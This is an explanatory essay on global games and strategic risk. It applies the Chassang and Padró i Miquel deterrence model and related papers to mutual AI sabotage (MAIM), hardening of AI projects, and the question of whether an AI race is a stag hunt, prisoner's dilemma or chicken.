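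The results also differed greatly between cities. When five of seven players had to cooperate to succeed and the sure sum was €7.50, the estimated chance of success was 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona, although the Barcelona sample was small. An observer who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted which of these groups would cooperate. In 43% of the games, however, Heinemann and colleagues could predict success or failure from the payoffs alone with less than a 5% chance of error, whichever city the players came from.

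The theory was more useful as advice than as a description of how people played. A simple rule based on it is to treat every possible number of cooperating players, from none to all, as equally likely. Following this rule would have left 78% of players in Frankfurt, 88% in Cologne and 65% in Barcelona better off on average than their own choices did, even after allowing for their dislike of risk. It would not necessarily have increased cooperation, because in games where cooperation succeeded only if everyone cooperated, following the rule usually meant taking the sure sum.

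### From students to governments

Students in the speculation experiment earned between €14 and €22 on average, depending on the session. The directions of the effects probably carry over to decisions with higher stakes better than the numbers do. People used cutoffs in every experiment that tested for them, and they took fewer risks when the safe option improved or when they needed more partners. The cutoffs varied with the accuracy of signals, the order of the games and the city where the experiment took place.

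Larger stakes would probably make people more cautious. Heinemann and colleagues expect this because people dislike risk more when the sums are larger, and they saw the effect in two earlier sessions with higher payments. In the laboratory, more caution means less cooperation. Caution could make a government either more or less likely to cooperate, because racing has a fixed payoff only in the model. A leader who fears that haste will cause an accident may see restraint as the safer choice.

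Each student also decided alone, whereas a cabinet might reason through more steps than a student or might give its most frightened member a veto. Players in the speculation experiment could not talk to each other, and the experimenters called the options A and B to avoid suggesting an attack. They also told players exactly how accurate the signals were and, after each round, what the true value had been. A government that races may never find out whether restraint would have worked, so it has less chance to correct a mistaken fear.

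Players' optimism about each other may be the result that is hardest to apply to rival governments. The players were mostly students at the same university with no history of conflict. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people may expect more cooperation from a group of similar people, which could explain some of the gap between Frankfurt, where the students came from more varied backgrounds, and the other two cities. Two rival governments have much less in common than any of these groups, and each employs officials to consider the worst the other might do.

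## How a first-strike advantage can undermine peace

The players in those experiments could not attack each other. When attack is possible, a state that stays peaceful risks more than wasted effort, because a rival that strikes first may leave it much worse off than if it had struck too. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) modeled this danger in a global game in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a later version with the same title and main results (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010).

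Scholars broadly agree that nuclear weapons helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other directly, and that semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. This difference is puzzling if weapons keep the peace by making war more painful, because rifles also make war more painful.

### Peace or attack

In each period, two sides choose at the same time between peace and attack. If both choose peace, they receive its benefits and choose again in the next period. If either attacks, war begins, neither side makes any further choices, and each receives a single payoff for the whole war.

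| | Rival chooses peace | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from peace | π now, and the game continues | S |
| Payoff from attack | F | W |

If only one side attacks, the attacker gets F and its victim gets S. If both attack, each gets W. F is larger than W because surprise helps the attacker, and W is larger than S because a side that will be at war anyway would rather not be caught unprepared.

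The discount factor δ (delta) measures how much a side values next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, lasting peace is worth π + 0.9π + 0.81π and so on, which adds up to 10π. In general it is worth π/(1 − δ).

Suppose first that π is common knowledge. A side that expects peace compares π/(1 − δ) with F, so peace can last if

π ≥ (1 − δ)F.

W and S don't matter here, because neither side expects an attack. There is always a second equilibrium in which both attack, since W is larger than S.

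Now suppose that the value of peace varies from period to period, and that each side sees the current value with a small private error. In the most peaceful equilibrium, a side chooses peace if its reading is above a cutoff and attacks if it is below. As in the basic global game, a side whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to do either. Peace then gives it an average of ½π/(1 − δ) + ½S, and attack gives it ½F + ½W. As the private errors vanish, and then the variation in the value of peace vanishes too, peace can last only if

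π > (1 − δ)(F + W − S).

Chassang and Padró i Miquel call F − π/(1 − δ) the predatory incentive, which is what a side gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. They call W − S the preemptive incentive, which is what a side gains by attacking rather than staying peaceful when its rival attacks. Only the predatory incentive matters under common knowledge, but fear of attack makes the preemptive incentive matter too under strategic risk, where the two sides may read the situation differently.

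Take δ = 0.9 and suppose that both sides replace their weapons with more destructive ones.

| | F | W | S | Lowest π with common knowledge | Lowest π under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapons | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| New weapons | 7.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The new weapons make war worse for everyone, including the attacker. If π is common knowledge, they make peace easier to keep. But under strategic risk, a peace worth 1.05 per period survives with the old weapons and fails with the new ones. The victim of a surprise attack loses an extra 2, and the fear of being that victim outweighs the smaller reward for attacking.

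The value of restraint in the basic game, θ, reflects the same change. With the old weapons, staying peaceful gains 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 against a peaceful rival and loses 2 against an attacker, so θ is about 0.56. With the new weapons, the gain is 3 and the loss is 3.5, so θ falls to about 0.46, below the tipping point of one half.

### Why the fear remains when the noise is almost gone

When private errors are tiny, the two sides nearly always make the same choice, so a surprise attack on a peaceful rival almost never happens. W − S still matters because it determines where the cutoff is.

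With the old weapons and a π of 1.05, future peace is worth 0.9 × 10.5, or 9.45. If relations become so bad that peace today is worth less than −1.45, peace is worth less than 8 in total, and a side attacks whatever it expects its rival to do. As in the basic global game, fear of such an attack leads sides with higher readings to attack too, up to a reading of 0.55. Since a day's peace is usually worth 1.05, fear causes a war only on unusually bad days.

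With the new weapons, the value of peace has to fall below −1.95 before a side attacks regardless of what it expects the other to do. But each side now has more to lose by guessing wrong about the other, so fear of being attacked leads it to attack at any value up to 1.55. That is above the usual value of peace, so both sides attack on an ordinary day. Their fear stems from the possibility of values below −1.95, even though neither side thinks the value is that low.

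In the basic game, restraint is dominant when θ is above 1. In this game, restraint is never dominant, however valuable peace is, because an attack destroys the peace and leaves a peaceful victim with S. Two sides that firmly expect war will therefore fight even when π is far above the threshold. The formula shows when peace can last but doesn't explain how the two sides come to expect peace.

The formula also assumes that uncertainty in the private readings vanishes first, so that they are much more accurate than what both sides know in advance about the value of peace. If both knew that peace was worth almost exactly 1.05 every year, this shared knowledge would work like a precise public report. Judging by Morris and Shin's results on public signals, peace might then last at values of π that the formula rules out.

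### Rifles and nuclear weapons

More weapons help peace under strategic risk only if they lower F + W − S. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyze this condition for two sides that fight over a prize. Each side's share depends on how its weapons compare with its rival's, and the damage it suffers depends on the rival's weapons. A surprise attack makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less effective.

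Suppose, for example, that the prize is 5, and that surprise doubles the effect of the attacker's weapons and halves the effect of the victim's. Arsenals with an effective size of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 do damage of 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 9 respectively. Any arsenal with an effective size of 16 or more does damage of 10, because there is nothing left to destroy. With δ at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Lowest π with common knowledge | Lowest π under strategic risk |
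|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | −2.5 | −8 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 8 | −1 | −6.5 | −9 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 16 | −5 | −7.5 | −9 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

With common knowledge, every increase in weapons makes peace easier to keep. Under strategic risk, going from one weapon each to two makes it much harder, because the victim of a surprise attack suffers damage of 5 instead of 1 while the attacker still suffers very little. When each side has 16 weapons, even a successful attacker suffers nearly as much as its victim, and the two sides would keep the peace even if it were mildly unpleasant.

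Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove two general versions of this. Peace is easiest to keep when arsenals become extremely large, provided that W − S is then at its smallest. And if the damage rises steeply enough at some arsenal size, more weapons make war more likely in a range just below that size. They call such weapons disruptive. Rifles could fall in this range and nuclear weapons beyond it, which would explain the puzzle, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel don't test the explanation against data on actual wars.

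Very destructive weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive a first strike. If a surprise attack could destroy all of the victim's weapons, the attacker would suffer no damage, and even huge arsenals would preserve peace no better than no weapons at all.

### When one side is stronger

If the two sides have different payoffs, peace can last under strategic risk when lasting peace is worth more than F to both and

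(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

where V is π/(1 − δ) and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the two sides. This is another way of writing the earlier rule that the two sides' confidence requirements must add up to less than 100%. Because the formula multiplies the two fears, a very small fear on one side can cancel out a large fear on the other.

In the earlier example, two sides that each have two weapons need peace to be worth 0.90. In a variation, one side builds up while the other keeps its two weapons.

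- If the stronger side has twice as many weapons, the threshold barely moves, to 0.86.
- If it has four times as many, the threshold falls to 0.54.
- If it is overwhelmingly stronger, the threshold approaches 0.45.

An overwhelmingly strong side wins the whole prize whether or not it moves first. Its weak rival gets nothing and suffers the full damage in any war, so it has no incentive to preempt. Only the strong side's greed then threatens peace. With common knowledge, where only greed matters, inequality always makes peace harder to keep. In this example, inequality raises the threshold from 0.35 to 0.45.

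The weaker side's weapons still matter because they limit what the stronger side gains by attacking. Against an overwhelming rival, an almost unarmed state needs peace to be worth at least 0.50, but that threshold falls to 0 if the state has eight weapons. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that policies to even out the strength of two hostile groups may be misguided, but they don't recommend leaving one side defenceless.

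### Help that arrives late

Suppose an outside power promises to stop any war after a delay and impose a settlement. If π is common knowledge, this promise makes war more likely unless the outside power can intervene immediately. The attacker keeps the gains of its first strike and avoids a long war, so it has less to fear from attacking.

Under strategic risk, the promise also helps the victim. Suppose an attacker gets 2 in the first period of a war and 0.3 in each later one, while its victim gets −0.4 in every period. If both sides attack at once, each gets 0.2. The settlement is worth 0.5 per period to each side, and δ is again 0.9.

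| | Lowest π with common knowledge | Lowest π under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Settlement after one period | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The promise of a settlement makes launching a surprise attack more tempting, but it also makes the prospect of being attacked much less frightening. The second effect is larger here, so the promise helps peace.

This depends on the victim staying badly off. If the victim could recover after the first period and then do as well as if it had also attacked, it would have little to fear even without outside help. The threshold under strategic risk would be 0.53 without intervention and 0.71 with it, so promising to intervene would do harm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore think outside intervention suits conflicts in which the victim of a first strike keeps falling further behind.

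### What the model leaves out

The model takes the payoffs F, W and S as given, so they don't depend on how the two sides fight. It also doesn't let the sides bargain. Two governments that both expect to lose by war might agree to divide the prize instead, and explaining why they sometimes can't is a large subject. Nor do the sides choose how much to arm. The model shows how a given arsenal affects the chance of peace, but not why two sides would buy weapons that make both less safe. Chassang and Padró i Miquel name the choice of how much to arm as an obvious next step, along with the link between the benefits of peace and the likelihood of future conflict.

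Two other simplifications in the model matter for technology races. A single attack ends the peace for good, so the model leaves out small provocations and measured replies. The balance of strength never changes, so the model also leaves out preventive attacks on a rival that is growing stronger.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace in AI

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI relies on each side's ability to attack the other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance rather than wait to see which happened, and that no state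 would make such a bid because each could foresee the sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Proposals for keeping it from getting out of hand include having states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and let each other verify what their projects are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of sabotage might emerge by default, citing precedents such as the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's.

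In the basic game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, because the rival would wreck the project before it succeeded. That raises θ and makes restraint more attractive. But both states must now also decide whether to sabotage first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this decision for armies and armed groups, so applying their model to AI projects is an extrapolation, and the numbers that follow are invented.

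In this example, peace means that neither state sabotages the other. F is the payoff to a state that disables its rival's project by surprise, S is the payoff to the state whose project is disabled, and W is the payoff when both strike at the same time. As before, suppose peace is worth 1.05 per period and δ is 0.9.

If the victim can retaliate in kind, it matters little who strikes first, because both projects are ruined. With F, W and S at 4, 3 and 2.5, peace needs to be worth only 0.45 to last under strategic risk. If a successful first strike puts the victim permanently behind, the payoffs might be 8, 3 and −2, and peace would need to be worth 1.30. Peace worth 1.05 would last in both cases with common knowledge, but under strategic risk it would last only if the victim can retaliate.

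### Can the victim strike back?

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, thinks the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is backwards. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made a first strike pointless, while MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. They describe sabotage in their scheme as preemption, like the continuing American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. A state sabotages a project because the project is a threat, so the scheme doesn't depend on retaliation or on proof of who carried out an attack.

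This is a fair answer to how sabotage could discourage racing, but it doesn't explain what would discourage the sabotage. A nervous state might attack a project that was never a bid for dominance. For a given value of peace, the model offers only two protections against such an attack, and an ability to retaliate provides both. Either the attacker gains little, or the victim loses little by not having attacked too.

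A country that loses a data centre could still retaliate with spies, hackers and missiles, which is the best argument that mutual sabotage could be stable. But a secret way into a rival's computers may stop working once an attack has exposed similar ones. The attacker's advantage could also become permanent if its own AI project soon produced much better defences. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say it is unknown whether a victim could retaliate against advanced AI attacks.

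Retaliation could be far worse than the sabotage that provoked it. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the model, such a threat lowers F, so a frightened government is less likely to attack a harmless project. It also makes the government less likely to attack a dangerous one, which weakens the deterrent against racing.

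If striking at the same time as an opponent risked nuclear war, the payoff from doing so (W) could even fall below the payoff from absorbing the attack (S). A state in that position would have no incentive to preempt. Chassang and Padró i Miquel rule out this case by assumption.

### How much damage can sabotage do?

Sabotage might also be too weak to stop anyone from racing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it would probably delay an AI project without ending it. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises where players act as governments, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued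 more slowly. MIRI admits that the sample is small.

If MIRI is right, F is modest and S is not much worse than W. The governments would then have little reason to strike first, but also little reason to stop racing. A government that wanted a stronger deterrent could threaten targets outside the AI project, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate.

Sabotage that could end a project would deter racing more strongly, but it would also give each side more reason to strike first. For mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to deter racing without encouraging first strikes, sabotage has to be crippling and the victim has to be able to retaliate. Evidence that sabotage works supports only the first condition.

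Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025) raises a different objection to the deterrent. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or continues until a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because sabotage that starts small and escalates would make the riskiest methods more expensive and show how determined each side was. The RAND objection is strongest when the racing state would lose only the project. If sabotage could also lead to a wider war, racing until the attack comes would be much worse than stopping early.

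*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, goes further by giving the winner of the race a potentially infinite payoff. It concludes that racing always beats cooperation and that deterrence must be unstable. This conclusion follows from the size of the prize alone, because any chance of winning an infinite prize outweighs any finite punishment. A government that thought the prize was very large but finite could still find the risk too great.

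### Vulnerable or hardened projects

Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because a project that is safe from sabotage could become an unstoppable bid for dominance. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems, and both powers to pledge not to attack each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

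They disagree partly because they are trying to prevent different things. Hardening a project reduces its owner's loss from an attack, which raises the owner's S, and reduces the rival's gain from attacking, which lowers the rival's F. Both changes make sabotage less likely, but they also weaken the threat that was supposed to stop the owner from racing. A government should therefore want hardened projects if it mainly fears a panicked first strike, and vulnerable ones if it mainly fears a runaway race.

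Partial hardening could be worse than no hardening or full hardening. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. In the model's terms, partial hardening removes the milder attacks that a victim could absorb and answer, leaving those that would make a government most regret not striking first.

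The two sides don't have to be equally capable of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result on inequality supports a version of this in which the weaker side has enough ability to sabotage to make attacking it unattractive. Giving it more, to match the stronger side, could increase both sides' fear of a first strike.

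### What each side can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is mainly about mistakes in judging a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough, because new algorithms are harder to see than data centres. The article then describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is close, and so decides it must attack first.

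That spiral is the preemptive incentive described in words. The article attributes it to poor observation, but in the model it persists even when both sides have almost perfect private information. Better spying would prevent some false alarms but would not make a first strike less valuable. As long as W − S is large, two well-informed governments could still attack each other over a difference too small to measure.

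The argument over red lines is similar. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could say which advance would justify sabotage, because AI develops through many small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research by a huge fleet of AI systems, but argue that a deterrent can work without an exact line. They note that the United States has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by taking down its power grid.

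A vague line may be able to deter, but the outcome of a global game depends on whether the two sides know that they see the same thing. A precise line that each government checks only through its own spies still leaves room for private doubt. A rougher line could be safer if both governments could see that neither had crossed it, and each knew that the other could see this too.

### When peace itself is running out

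Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals.

Suppose the model is changed so that each period of peace carries a risk that the race ends in a disaster, such as a loss of control, that leaves both sides with 0. With the old weapons from the first example and a π of 1.05, lasting peace is worth 10.5 without the risk of disaster. A risk of 1% per period reduces that value to about 9.6. This is below the 10 that peace needs under strategic risk, so both sides attack, although they would still keep the peace if its value were common knowledge. At 5% per period, peace is worth about 7.2, less than the 8 a lone attacker gets, so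 each side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful.

This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the race itself is a source of danger. It also shows why the ability to sabotage adds to that danger. If neither side could disable the other's project, a 1% risk would be a reason to worry about the technology and perhaps to negotiate. But if either side can launch a surprise attack that the other can't recover from, the same risk is enough to start a war that common knowledge would have prevented.

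## Whether an AI race has the payoffs these models assume

Fear can make two states race instead of holding back only if each would hold back when it trusted the other to do so. Whether AI meets that condition depends on G and L from the basic game. G is the gain from choosing restraint when the rival is restrained, and L is the loss from choosing it when the rival races. If both are positive, the race is a stag hunt. If G is negative and L is positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma, a state races whatever it believes about the other. If both are negative, the game is chicken.

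### When fear makes a state back down

In chicken, a state gives way if it expects aggression and presses ahead if it expects the other to yield, so aggression comes from a lack of fear. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, worked out when a territorial dispute is a stag hunt and when it is chicken. Either side can leave the territory as it is or make a claim that it cannot withdraw. If only one side makes a claim, the other can concede or fight, and if both make claims, they fight.

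If moving first raises a side's chance of winning a fight, waiting while the other side moves becomes worse, so a side that fears the other will move has more reason to move itself. But moving while the other side waits also becomes more rewarding, which works against this effect by giving a side more reason to move when it expects the other to wait. The first effect is larger only if losing some territory hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Fighting must also do fairly little damage, or a side that expects the other to claim territory will concede.

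For example, suppose each side starts with half the territory and values a share at its square root, so half is worth 71% of the whole. If a war costs each side 10% of the whole territory's value, actions are strategic complements only if moving first raises the chance of winning from 50% to at least about 79%. If a war costs more than 21%, no first-mover advantage is large enough to make actions strategic complements.

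Baliga and Sjöström show that if the prize is more or less indivisible, so that both sides would gamble to get all of it, actions are always strategic substitutes: each side is less inclined to escalate when it expects the other to. An AI system that let its owner dominate everyone else would be that kind of prize, and a disaster on the way to it would be extremely damaging. Both features suggest that an AI race would be a game of chicken, which seems to count against the idea that fear drives it.

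However, their result holds only if a side can avoid conflict by giving way. They note that if the players feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, a high cost of conflict and a large first-mover advantage could make the players' actions complements instead. AI resembles this exception in one respect, because a rival's uncontrolled system could ruin even a state that gave way. Chicken is more plausible if most of the danger comes from two projects rushing side by side, because then one state could remove much of it by dropping out.

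Reassurance helps when actions are complements, but when they are substitutes, looking weak invites a challenge. Even making conflict more harmful to both sides can backfire. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, increasing the harm from a low level makes conflict more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more. Conflict becomes less likely only once the harm is high enough. They think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations. Khrushchev helped the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would back down.

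In their model, the prospect of a second round can also restrain both sides. In one example, each side makes a claim 20% of the time when the dispute happens only once. If there will be a second round, neither makes a claim in the first, because the loser would fight harder to recover what it had lost. An AI race might lack this restraint, because there would be no second round if the winner became permanently dominant.

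### The argument that racing is dominant

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his claim that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a state stands to gain enormously by racing while its rival holds back, and to lose as much if the roles are reversed.

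*Against racing to AGI* sets out this view as a prisoner's dilemma before criticising it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. G is therefore −1, L is 2 and θ is −1, so no amount of trust would produce restraint.

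Supporters of racing give several reasons to think its downsides are modest. The benefits of safe AGI would arrive sooner. Safety researchers may need advanced systems both to study and to help with their work, so slowing down might not make anyone much safer. And if AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow into a decisive one.

But the case for racing also assumes that some other country is racing or is likely to. If racing were a dominant strategy, this assumption would be unnecessary, because a state would race even against a rival it knew to be restrained. Someone who wants to race only because China might is describing a stag hunt with very little trust. The prisoner's dilemma fits a government that wants dominance for itself. Some advocates do want dominance for their own side. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calling in 2024 for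 democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

### The argument that the problem is trust

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that under these assumptions, racing is dangerous even for a state that races alone.

The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading project before it finished. Rivals would have less reason to attack if they could steal the research, but then the leader would gain little. The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and it would probably have to improve faster than safety research could follow to give a decisive advantage at all. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system could use it against their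 own country's institutions.

If these dangers are serious enough, a state would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, so G is positive. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which mutual restraint gives each state 10 and mutual racing gives each 1. When the payoffs are arranged as their argument requires, a state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. θ is then 8/9, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

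Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples is much less hopeful. A government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would hold back too, so θ is just 0.1. If it also allows for an even chance of losing the race when both sides build, θ rises only to about 0.18. The game is still a stag hunt, but small private doubts would lead both sides to race. Adding the risks of war and tyranny would raise θ, though they don't estimate those risks.

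*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar case in two steps. It first lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because AI brings several separate dangers and technical safety research addresses only some of them. Even if every system did what its owner wanted, a country could still misuse one or start a war to stop a rival from getting one. But racing is still the dominant strategy after this step, and a state that gains by racing against a restrained rival is not in a stag hunt, however bad a mutual race would be.

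The second step is therefore more important. It lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that the winner may not dominate anyone. Dominance might require a lead of many generations of AI, which would be hard to keep if rivals could steal or sabotage the leading system. Racing alone then has the same payoff as mutual restraint, so G and θ are both 0. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state would still do at least as well by racing, and would do better if there were any chance that its rival raced.

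The argument favors restraint only if cooperation also brings the extra benefits that *Against racing to AGI* expects, such as joint work on safety. The paper argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. It also argued that a state's conduct affects what its rival does. A government that started racing because it thought a race was inevitable could convince its rival of the same thing.

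### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before restraint serves a state's interests. Two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing means developing superintelligence with maximum safety, so one of them still wins eventually. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

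In this example, two equally capable states compete and the winner takes everything (W = 1). In the case with sharp technological forecasts, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Converting the payoffs to θ gives the following results.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | θ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 | Race |
| 2 | 0.21 | Depends on the rival; racing is risk-dominant |
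| 3 | 0.52 | Depends on the rival; restraint is risk-dominant |
| 5 | 0.80 | Depends on the rival; restraint is risk-dominant |
| 9 | 1.00 | Pause |

Racing is dominant if C is below about 1.6, and pausing is dominant if it is above about 8.9. In between, the game is a stag hunt, and Roussel and colleagues don't predict which equilibrium the states will reach. If each state had a slightly different private estimate of C, the theory of global games would imply that they race below a tipping point of about 2.9 and pause above it. Two governments that thought a catastrophe was twice as bad as victory was good would therefore probably both race, even though both would prefer a mutual pause.

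A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, the range in which trust matters is about 0.8 to 5.9. If W stays at 1 but forecasts are half as sharp, a head start matters less and the range is about 0.8 to 2.2. The formulas never produce a game of chicken when C is positive.

When one state is ahead, it needs less assurance to pause and the laggard needs more. At a C of 3, two equal states each need to be 48% sure that the other will pause. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so both pause if their private errors are small. If one state would win 75% of the time when both move at the same pace, it needs to be only 13% sure, but its rival needs to be 92% sure. These add up to more than 100%, so both race. If the leader would win 90% of the time, it pauses whatever the laggard does when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, but the laggard races.

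These figures depend on generous assumptions about pausing. In the model, a state that pauses and wins is perfectly safe, but the 15% risk comes from surveys about the dangers of advanced AI, which don't show how much of the danger a pause would remove. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the cost of losing control as rising, but much of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, which cannot show whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or 5. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

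### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter a state from deploying AGI first. The state that deploys first gets AGI's value if AGI is safe, but both states suffer the same loss, D, if it isn't. Because D is the same whether a state is first or second, it cancels out when the state compares the two positions.

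Suppose AGI is worth 2 to the first state to deploy it and nothing to the second, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If D, the loss each state suffers when AGI is unsafe, is 20, the first state expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −3.4, and the second expects −4. Being first is better by 0.6, so a state deploys even though it expects a heavy loss. If D rises to 100, the expected payoffs are −19.4 and −20, and the difference is still 0.6.

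Tan calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, states deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, but deploying carries an expected loss until AGI is worth 6.25. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D is 100, the break-even value rises to 26.25, while states still deploy at 1.25.

The calculation leaves out what happens if neither state deploys. Tan assumes the race has already started and that each state takes its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to enter the race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage.

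The result changes if the example also allows mutual restraint, with a payoff of 0 to each side. When D is 20, a state gains 3.4 by holding back against a restrained rival, so G is 3.4. If both try to deploy and chance decides who is first, each expects −3.7, which is 0.3 better than letting the rival go first, so L is 0.3. θ is then about 0.92, and it rises above 0.98 when D is 100. The payoffs that make preemption unavoidable in Tan's model therefore also make restraint very attractive to states that can still trust each other.

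The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of L but not out of G. Much the same happens in Roussel and colleagues' model, where pausing while the rival races reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win anyway, but pausing when the rival has also paused reduces it from 12% to zero. The two papers differ less on the payoffs than on what each state should expect the other to do, which is the question the theory of global games was developed to answer.

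The two models make different predictions about a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it would make restraint easier by making catastrophe seem worse. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The outcome would be hard to interpret, though, because even in a stag hunt two frightened states might keep racing if neither expected the other to stop.

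Tan also considers states that each believe their own AI would be safer than the other's. A larger catastrophe then gives each state more reason to deploy first, to keep a rival it considers less careful from doing so. Suppose AGI is again worth 2 and D is 20, but each state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 30%. L rises from 0.3 to 5.3, and θ falls to about 0.39. Both states would still prefer that nobody deployed, but racing is now risk-dominant. Governments that agree about the danger of AI can therefore race because they distrust each other's safety work.

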